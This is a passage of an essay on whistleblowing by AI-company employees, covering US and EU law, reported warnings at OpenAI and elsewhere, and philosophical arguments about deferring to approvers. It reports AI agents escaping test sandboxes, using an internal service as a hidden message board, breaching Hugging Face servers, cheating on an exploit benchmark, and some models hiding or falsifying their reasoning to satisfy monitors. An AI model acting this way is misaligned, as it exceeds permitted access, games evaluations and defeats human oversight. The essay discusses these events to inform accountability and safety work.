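The act doesn't protect employees' disclosures about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority, unless the employees reasonably believe that the disclosures are evidence of one of those same wrongs or dangers. A tester who merely thinks that her agency should have chosen a stricter standard is unprotected. But if she has evidence that a model will endanger particular people, the exception for danger covers her, even if the agency lawfully cleared the model.

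The case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, concerned a different limit on the act. In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals about a possible hijacking plot. Soon afterwards it cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel costs. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal, and complained to a supervisor, who told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA reversed them within a day. In 2006, the TSA fired MacLean for disclosing sensitive security information without permission.

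The act doesn't protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the government argued that the TSA's regulations had prohibited this one. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the act, so the majority concluded that "law" alone didn't include an agency's regulations. The statute authorizing the regulations didn't itself prohibit the disclosure, because it left the TSA to decide what to keep secret.

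The Court's ruling prevents an agency from approving a risky decision and then using its own secrecy regulation to remove its employees' protection. Congress can still prohibit a disclosure by statute, and separate rules apply to classified information. The Court did not decide whether MacLean had reasonably believed that the cancellations were dangerous.

MacLean had gone to a reporter, and the Supreme Court didn't treat that as a reason to deny him protection. His case also complicates a claim by Ganz and Koch, who write that legal protection for public disclosure is unprecedented in the United States and advise legislators not to propose it. Their description does fit the AI laws.

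### The European definition of a breach

Since August 2026, people whose employment contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection when they report breaches of the AI Act, as Kodama and Chen explain. The protection comes from Directive 2019/1937. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would probably not have it, even if her company sells the agent in Paris.

The directive covers reports of breaches of certain EU rules. Unlike California's general law, it defines a breach to include acts that defeat the object or purpose of those rules, as well as unlawful acts. For example, the AI Act's safety requirements for powerful models apply to companies that train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploy it in the EU. A developer might divide one training project into several nominally separate runs to keep each below that number. Even if an official confirmed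 that every run was under the limit, an employee could still report that the arrangement defeats the purpose of the rule.

This makes it harder for official approval to remove an employee's protection in Europe than under section 1102.5, but European protection still depends on a rule. If the AI Act doesn't address a danger, the company isn't defeating the Act's purpose, and the employee has no breach to report.

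The Code of Practice covers some of these dangers. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks from the companies' models, if those people have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise applies even if there has been no breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

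The directive can also protect an employee who goes to the press if she reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Authorities normally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. If an authority investigates carefully and stands by its approval, it may well have taken appropriate action, and the employee would then need evidence of imminent or manifest danger before publishing.

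### The bill before Congress

A federal law could give workers in every state the same protection, and would make them less dependent on state laws that the federal government may try to override. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House has also urged Congress to pre-empt such laws.

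U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that might let someone steal AI technology. AI violations include breaking federal laws on AI and failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

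The bill's wording about responding appropriately would matter most to an insider whose company has already approved the system. If the engineer's executives read her logs, discussed them for an hour and left the agent running the pumps, they would argue that they had responded appropriately. She wouldn't have to prove them wrong to keep her job, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But a detailed written analysis from the executives would make her belief harder to defend than a one-line dismissal would.

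Workers could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary for general readers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, reports that 22 groups wrote to the HELP Committee's chairman to support the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. In early November, Legal 500 described the bill as still pending.

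### People whose job is to report, and people who can't afford to lose it

Safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, routinely report risks as part of their work, which can weaken their protection in some states. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such people were "merely doing their job" and not whistleblowing. If the engineer mentioned the alarms in a routine test summary and lost her job a month later, the company could describe the summary as ordinary paperwork. A separate message stating the danger and asking for a decision would make this argument harder to sustain.

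California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations whether or not reporting is part of their job, so an employer can't argue under that law that a report is unprotected because making it was one of the employee's duties. SB 53 doesn't repeat this wording, but its whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for risk. If a court accepted the employer's argument, the section would protect almost no one.

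Foreign workers, who make up much of the industry's workforce, can also lose their visas if they lose their jobs, and may have to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch propose letting workers stay temporarily if they have reasonable cause for their complaint. SB 53 contains no such provision, and a state can't grant immigration status. The law does let a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the order kept her employed, it might also preserve her visa.

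The threat of losing equity can be as strong a deterrent to other workers as it was to Kokotajlo. Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, and Ganz and Koch estimate that 44% to 57% of that is equity. Existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly mention equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a worker recover lost equity, but she would have to risk it before she found out.

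## What happened when AI workers warned about work their executives had approved?

Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside organisations in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported the exchange that September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman.

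### The emails about monitoring

The executives had approved tests of what the new models could do. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests because testers can't measure a model's real abilities if it refuses dangerous requests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say that no extra security followed. The Times doesn't name the executives who replied, but staff told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions.

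OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the reply the Times printed, he didn't deny that the employees had sent the emails or explain why the executives had kept to the schedule.

Some named outsiders described a similar reception. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats, and says the report stalled until he contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. These cases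 make the employees' story more believable, although they concern different flaws and probably different staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack to May 2026, when agents in training were working in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. Many were not allowed to use the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents began using it as a message board, leaving files there as notes for one another. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about that time.

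On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

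Agents regained internet access the next day through another flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents searched other companies' systems for the answers.

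### Did the emails name what went wrong?

The workers' warnings identified an important part of the problem. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring since the attack and by then knew what to look for.

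Monitoring alone might not have been enough, though. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the people who answered its alert found the message board and let the test continue. More monitors would have sent more alerts to staff who had no clear rule for when to stop a test. The leaders who handled the July outage also didn't understand the importance of the message board, which colleagues had seen in May, so OpenAI restarted the tests without combining what its staff already knew.

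The Times's account of the emails doesn't mention Artifactory or agents working together, and it would be unfair to expect the employees to have predicted either. An executive who read that the tests lacked monitoring could have extended the existing monitors to cover those tests without knowing what the agents would do.

To close that gap, OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have".

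It is unclear whether the executives weighed the warning and accepted the risk, or barely considered it. The full emails might show which. Investigators may eventually read them, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### "Adult mode" and the dismissed researchers

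Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules for using the company's products. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature that became known as "adult mode". Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed it. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that it wasn't doing enough to keep adult material away from teenagers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

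OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She calls the allegation "absolutely false".

No public evidence shows which account is true. Thubron, in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, reports that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the feature. The council's request suggests her concern was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why she lost her job.

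Her objection combined two complaints that the law treats differently. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't normally protect someone for disagreeing about whether a company should sell erotica to adults, because that is a policy question. A report that the product would generate child sexual abuse material could come closer to a protected disclosure, because that material is illegal. SB 53 would probably not help with either complaint, since neither describes the kind of catastrophe it covers.

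A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

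Both sides could be partly right, because an employee may share sensitive information in order to raise a safety concern. Whether the law protects her depends largely on what she shared and with whom. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers also claimed their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak up. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since colleagues who don't know what happened may decide it is safer to stay quiet.

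### Two people who left and spoke publicly

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, so he knew the company's approval process firsthand. He resigned, and on 3 October 2026 published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *'Time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that it relied on releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged.

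Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement on X in early September and testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. He warned that leading AI companies don't know how to keep their systems from pursuing objectives that nobody assigned. He called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

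Outsiders can check part of what Robinson alleged by comparing the safeguards OpenAI described at each launch with those it added later, to see how often it made important changes only after something had gone wrong. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who signed the Right to Warn letter, had made much the same complaint two years earlier, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). It is harder to judge whether the company takes enough care, because people disagree about how much is enough. Robinson's standard is that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

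OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so several times in 2026, but that doesn't refute his warning, because a company can stop after an accident and still have taken too little care beforehand.

Coxon's claim is about the state of the technology, and the attack on Hugging Face supports it. OpenAI itself wrote that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". But it also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those protections. Developers therefore have some control over this behaviour, at least on one test. Some risk remains when a company runs very large numbers of agents, and the test doesn't show that the same protections would work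 with a more capable model.

The two employees who wrote the emails complained about a safeguard that an executive could have switched on. Robinson and Coxon criticised a company's culture and an industry's methods, which no single decision can fix. Their warnings are harder for an executive to act on and harder to disprove.

### Staff who think unreleased models are unsafe

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Mills (2026). Her Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

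The companies had approved training these models and using them internally, but no executive had approved their release. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They also said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the monitoring that OpenAI extended to more of its tests after the Hugging Face attack may become less useful, because it depends on what a model writes down.

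The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who knew what a release could involve told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

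Some leaders agree with their staff about the danger. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to do while nobody can reliably control the models, and whether a company should stop if its rivals don't.

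After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Outsiders currently can't assess the claims independently because the companies keep details of unreleased models secret, as Inc. Russia notes. More than two dozen sources are good evidence that the worry is common, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because colleagues could all be relying on the same few test results.

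### When executives held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The New York Times attributes the decision to security concerns that the company's researchers had raised, which makes it the clearest public example of executives heeding such a warning. By 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI was calling the decision a delay while it brought the model up to its internal safety standards. The warning had therefore led to more time and more work on the model, but perhaps not to a permanent block on its release.

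Executives had held models back before. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a group of more than 40 organisations because it could help hackers. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. By contrast, Anthropic said that month that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

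The August decision suggests that some concerns succeed partly because the company must show that a system is safe enough, which makes an insider's task much easier than if she had to show that it isn't. OpenAI slowed down because it couldn't show that the model was below a written threshold. The employees who emailed about monitoring had no comparable rule to cite, so the tests would continue unless they could persuade the executives that the danger justified a delay.

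The attack may also have changed the executives' minds. OpenAI's decisions to slow Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra came after July, when ignoring another warning would have looked much worse. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the attack, so executives don't always need an accident to persuade them. But the public record doesn't show how much any particular employee's objection influenced that decision.

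### A warning that the company reviewed and rejected

Blake Lemoine was an engineer at Google who tested LaMDA, a conversational AI model the company was developing, for discriminatory language. In 2022 he came to believe that it was sentient, and he took his claim to executives with transcripts of his conversations with it as evidence. Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. It placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and fired him that July, after he went public.

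Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google. LaMDA had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it could produce moving statements about its inner life whether or not it had one. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about what would count as good evidence of sentience in a machine, but Lemoine's transcripts couldn't show whether LaMDA was sentient.

Whether or not Google treated him fairly, it addressed the substance of his claim. According to the employees, the OpenAI executives responded to a concern about monitoring by citing the release schedule. A deadline may explain why a company accepts a risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

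### Warnings that the public never hears about

Lemoine's case is unusual because mistaken warnings seldom become news. When an employee raises a false alarm and a colleague explains the error, neither has much reason to call a reporter. Warnings that executives act on are almost as hard to find, since the accidents they might have prevented never happen. Reporters are much more likely to learn of a warning that executives ignored before something went wrong.

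Suppose staff at each of two companies send 200 warnings in a year, 20 of them correct. Executives at one company ignore two of the correct warnings, and executives at the other ignore 18. If a newspaper reports one ignored correct warning from each company, the two look equally careless to its readers. The readers also never hear about the 180 mistaken warnings at each company, so they might conclude that employees who warn of danger are usually right, when nine out of ten warnings were wrong.

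The known cases can't show how often AI executives ignore good warnings, or how often a worried employee turns out to be right. Most of these cases also come from OpenAI. The Times reports that OpenAI's models account for the largest known number of "concerning" incidents, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests too. OpenAI may handle warnings worse than its rivals, or reporters may have more sources there.

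Companies could produce better evidence by recording each warning, their response, and whether the danger later proved real. A board could start with the quarterly reports on the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, and check how often the company dismissed a concern that later proved correct. But emails to executives, like those the two OpenAI employees sent, wouldn't appear in those reports unless someone also raised the concern through the channel.

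## Why might an insider defer to the people who approved a system?

Blake Lemoine went public with his belief that LaMDA was sentient after a team at Google reviewed and rejected his evidence. Many people would say he should have deferred to the team. Philosophers have developed the reasons for deference mostly by considering citizens, soldiers and jailers, but those reasons also apply to an engineer who thinks her executives have approved an unsafe AI system.

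### The approver may know more

The engineer at the water company has seen the agent's logs, but the executives may have seen much more. Suppose the utility's pipes have mechanical relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software does. Silencing an alarm would then do little harm, but an engineer who had never visited the site might not know about the valves. Approvers may also have confidential test results, or advice from specialists in a field she has never studied.

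The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses "theoretical authority" to mean someone whose judgment gives others a reason to believe something. For example, a patient who feels well should usually believe a doctor who has seen their scan and says they are ill.

The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria applied similar reasoning to war. As Estlund explains in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Vitoria thought that a king deciding alone would make mistakes, so he should consult the many and "the wise and reliable". After that, most citizens could treat the decision as their best evidence that the war was just. Estlund thinks this expects too much of any real procedure. Even a properly run trial can convict an innocent man, and someone who grew up with him may have good reason to doubt the verdict.

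The engineer can reply more simply that her logs are newer than the approval. She can also easily find out whether the people who approved the system know something she doesn't, by sending them the logs and asking what she has missed. If there are relief valves, her manager can tell her so in one sentence. If the explanation is confidential, he can at least tell her whether anyone has examined the silenced alarms. Instead, he tells her that the executives approved the system in March, which gives her no new information about the alarms. Approval by a government laboratory would lower her estimate of the risk only to the extent that its tests covered the pumps.

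### Raz on authority as a service

People also follow instructions without being persuaded that the instructions are right. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

His main test is the "normal justification thesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An authority normally has a claim on someone if she would probably follow the reasons that already apply to her better by accepting its directives as binding than by judging those reasons herself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, adds two conditions. The authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons, and acting correctly must matter more in that area than deciding for oneself.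 For example, a daughter should choose her own husband even if her parents might choose better, but nobody has a similar claim to decide about water pressure for themselves.

Suppose the engineer and the executives disagree about 20 releases, and the executives are right about 15 of them. If she can't tell in advance which five they will get wrong, she does better by always following them than by always following her own judgment. This helps explain why Raz thinks an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. On his view, if the executives have already weighed the drawbacks of a delay against the risk of an accident, she shouldn't weigh them again when she decides whether to comply.

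But she may be able to tell which decisions they will get wrong. Suppose that in five of the 20 disputes she had data the executives hadn't seen, and she was right in four of those five. The executives were then right in 14 of the other 15. If she deferred only when they had seen her data, she would act correctly 18 times out of 20, compared with 15 if she always deferred. By Raz's own test, she should then defer in most disputes but not in the one over the pumps, at least until the executives have read the July logs.

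Authority can also be limited to certain subjects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employee should defer to her manager's instruction even if she thinks another task would be more efficient, but she may not have to defer if she thinks the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

Raz later added that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether subjects must also believe that the authority is legitimate. The knowability requirement alone is a problem for a company that asks staff to trust a safety review but won't tell them who carried it out or what it covered.

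Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are "reasons of the wrong kind" for giving someone authority. A rival company's chief engineer might give the engineer better instructions than her manager, but he has no right to give her orders. Her employer can answer that she agreed to take its instructions when she accepted the job. An article in the magazine Lacuna considers the same argument about soldiers who volunteered, and concludes that a promise to follow orders provides only limited justification. The engineer's promise also can't bind the people who live above the water mains, because they never agreed to anything.

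### Estlund on honest mistakes

The philosopher David Estlund argues that someone can have a duty to carry out a decision even if she knows it is wrong. In his main example, a jailer named Jason has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has honestly but mistakenly convicted an innocent man. Jason could let the prisoner escape without anyone knowing he meant to, but Estlund thinks Jason should keep him in jail.

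Estlund changes the case for readers who disagree. In the new version, the prisoner did embezzle $1,000, but the court gave him 20 years when anything over five is indefensible. It is less tempting here to say that Jason should secretly open the door after the fifth year. Estlund then extends the argument to an executioner, and to a soldier whose country made an honest mistake in going to war.

The engineer's equivalent would be to cut the agent's connection to the pumps and make it look like a fault. On this view she shouldn't, provided that the decision to connect it meets conditions like these:

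- The people who decide have legitimate authority and make an honest, competent effort to find the right answer.
- Their procedure tends to find it. Letting citizens vote on whom they would like to jail would be fair, in the sense that everyone has one vote, but it wouldn't justify jailing anyone, because nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty.
- For a decision to go to war, the procedure is democratic and open to vigorous public debate. Severe restrictions on debate, official deception, and a large imbalance of power in favour of those eager for war all count against it, so secrecy can be a defect in the procedure itself.
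- The mistake is within a "range of error". An order loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the authority states them, or if those facts are not even close to a reasonable reading of the evidence.

The last condition allows for small wrongs. Soldiers might have to obey an order to save food by serving prisoners of war two meals a day, even if the prisoners are entitled to three. They would have no duty to obey an order to torture prisoners.

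Company approvals can fail these conditions in ways that jury verdicts usually don't. Executives often gain from a launch, while jurors gain nothing from a conviction. If executives approve a system mainly to meet a release date, they resemble the citizens who vote on whom they would like to jail. Even an honest and competent March review by the executives might not have covered the pumps. Until someone with authority has examined the silenced alarms, the engineer can't say that other people have "duly looked after" them, as Jason can about the question of guilt.

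Some philosophers reject the argument even when the procedure is good. Jeff McMahan holds that no institution can make it permissible to execute someone the executioner knows is innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must either say that Jason should also ignore the verdict or explain why only death makes a difference. Massimo Renzo takes a middle position in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018). He thinks a good-faith order from a legitimate state creates a real duty to obey, but other reasons can outweigh that duty if the war is unjust. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates the seriously wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that don't.

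That objection matters to the engineer because "not even close" is vague, as Estlund admits. Leaving the agent on the pumps might be a tolerable mistake if silenced alarms hardly ever cause a burst main, but nobody at the company knows how often they do. Also, Jason's prisoner is subject to the court that convicted him, whereas the townspeople at risk aren't subject to a software company. A decision by the utility or its regulator would carry more authority for them than one by the engineer's executives.

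Estlund also leaves room for an exception if the jailer saw the crime and knows the prisoner didn't commit it. The engineer's logs give her nearly that kind of knowledge about the alarms, but not about burst mains.

### The division of roles

An organisation can't function if every member reopens every decision. Vitoria warned that if subjects refused to serve in a war until they were satisfied that it was just, "the state would fall into grave peril". Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, added that people should sometimes hope that even an unjust war succeeds, and that in those cases they should also want soldiers who disagree to obey its legitimate commanders.

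Suppose a release needs work from 40 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a safe product is dangerous. If any of them can block the release, about 55% of safe releases would be blocked, even though each person judges 98% of them correctly.

Another argument for deferring is based on fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Christopher Wellman's view that citizens who benefit when others obey the law owe their own fair share of obedience. Similarly, the engineer benefits whenever colleagues carry out decisions that she supported and they opposed, so it would be unfair for her to cooperate only when she gets her way.

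The best reply is that dividing the work is safe only if someone is responsible for each part. The executives may assume the product team tested the pump controls, while the product team assumes the March approval covered them. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests without combining what different staff knew about the agents' message board.

A tester can also do her job and send new logs to the executives without taking the decision away from them. Estlund thinks soldiers' opinions about a war matter more to a good decision than a jailer's opinion about a verdict, because soldiers may have information and arguments that their country needs. Testers are more like soldiers in this respect. A company that fears endless argument could agree to reopen a decision only when someone brings new evidence, which the engineer has.

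### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every insider is honest and usually right, a large group of them will probably include someone who makes a serious mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

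When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If 100 insiders know about a safe system and each has a 2% chance of publicly disclosing a mistaken concern, the chance of at least one mistaken disclosure is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If every concern first goes to a body that independently rejects nine in ten mistaken ones, each insider's chance falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one mistaken disclosure to about 18%.

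Both figures assume that insiders make mistakes independently. If all 100 relied on the same misleading chart and always made the same mistake, the chance without any check would be only 2%. Real colleagues' mistakes probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

The 18% figure also doesn't show that the checking body is any good. A body that discarded nine in ten alarms without reading them would produce the same figure, but it would also discard nine in ten correct alarms. A checking body's value depends on how well it tells mistaken alarms from correct ones, which is hard if its members report to the executive who approved the system.

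Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone. They can do this by pooling their information, voting, deferring to an existing institution or requiring stronger evidence before they act. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate that the benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds zero by about the size of a typical error.

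The obvious step for the engineer is to ask her colleagues what they make of the logs. If 30 of them have studied the logs and none is worried, she may have misread something. But their silence is no evidence that the agent is safe if they are worried and afraid to speak, or if none of them has read the logs.

The main objection to the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government, and that acting alone may have done good in the past mainly because most people were too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse”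 Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against them.

AI workers may still be too deferential, since they risk their pay, equity and visas by speaking out. If fear silences nine in ten people who would otherwise go public, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls to 18%, even without a body to check their concerns. But fear also silences people whose concerns are correct, not only those who are mistaken.

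The curse can also be a reason to doubt the approvers. Suppose 20 companies could each sell an agent that controls pumps, the product is unsafe, and each company has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one company sells it is about 64%.

The curse is a much stronger argument against public disclosure than against reporting to someone who can check the claim. The 100 insiders will raise two mistaken alarms on average. If a safety team spends a day checking each one, the company loses two days' work. If the insiders go to a newspaper instead, the company may lose customers over a danger that doesn't exist, and in a case like the HIV discovery, the disclosure itself could lead to deaths. A regulator can also check a report before acting on it, though an investigation takes more work than a conversation with the safety team.

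### Obeying, staying silent and changing one's mind

Deference could require the engineer to obey a decision, keep quiet about her objections, or stop believing her own evidence. The five arguments support these to different degrees.

| Argument | Obey? | Stay silent? | Stop believing her evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, if the approver has seen her evidence and more | Only if a good answer resolves her concern | She should be less confident, but only as far as the approver knows more |
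| Authority | Yes, within the authority's scope | Only where the authority's scope covers reporting | No |
| Fair procedure | Yes, if the procedure meets the conditions | No, she may object first | No |
| Division of roles | Yes, in most cases | No, if reporting is part of her role | No |
| Unilateralist's curse | Yes, if refusing would let her block the decision alone | In public, often; to someone who can check, no | She should be less confident if well-informed colleagues disagree |

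The strongest case for an insider changing her mind is the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions, and who each know what the other has concluded, can't continue to disagree. If the executives have read her logs and still think the agent is safe, she should at least wonder why. But Bostrom and colleagues note that real people rarely start with the same assumptions. They suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for people who accept a group's decision without accepting its reasons.

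Estlund likewise separates a soldier's opinion of an order from his decision to obey it. Lefkowitz (2010) argues in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice* that Estlund's theory allows soldiers to assess the justice of the wars they fight.

An insider's deference is hardest to justify when she doesn't tell the approvers about her concerns. On Raz's account, executives' directives deserve obedience partly because the executives have weighed the relevant reasons, and they can't weigh evidence that she keeps from them. Similarly, Jason may have a duty to contest the court's verdict before he carries it out. The court can then consider his protest and still keep to its decision.

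Obedience is the most widely supported reason to defer, but it requires less than an employer might want. Jason and the engineer may each resign if they give due notice. If the executives read the July logs and keep the agent running, the engineer may have good reason not to sabotage the connection. An order to delete the logs would be much harder to defend, because without them nobody could find out if the decision was a mistake.

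## What does a government approval show about the safety of an AI model?

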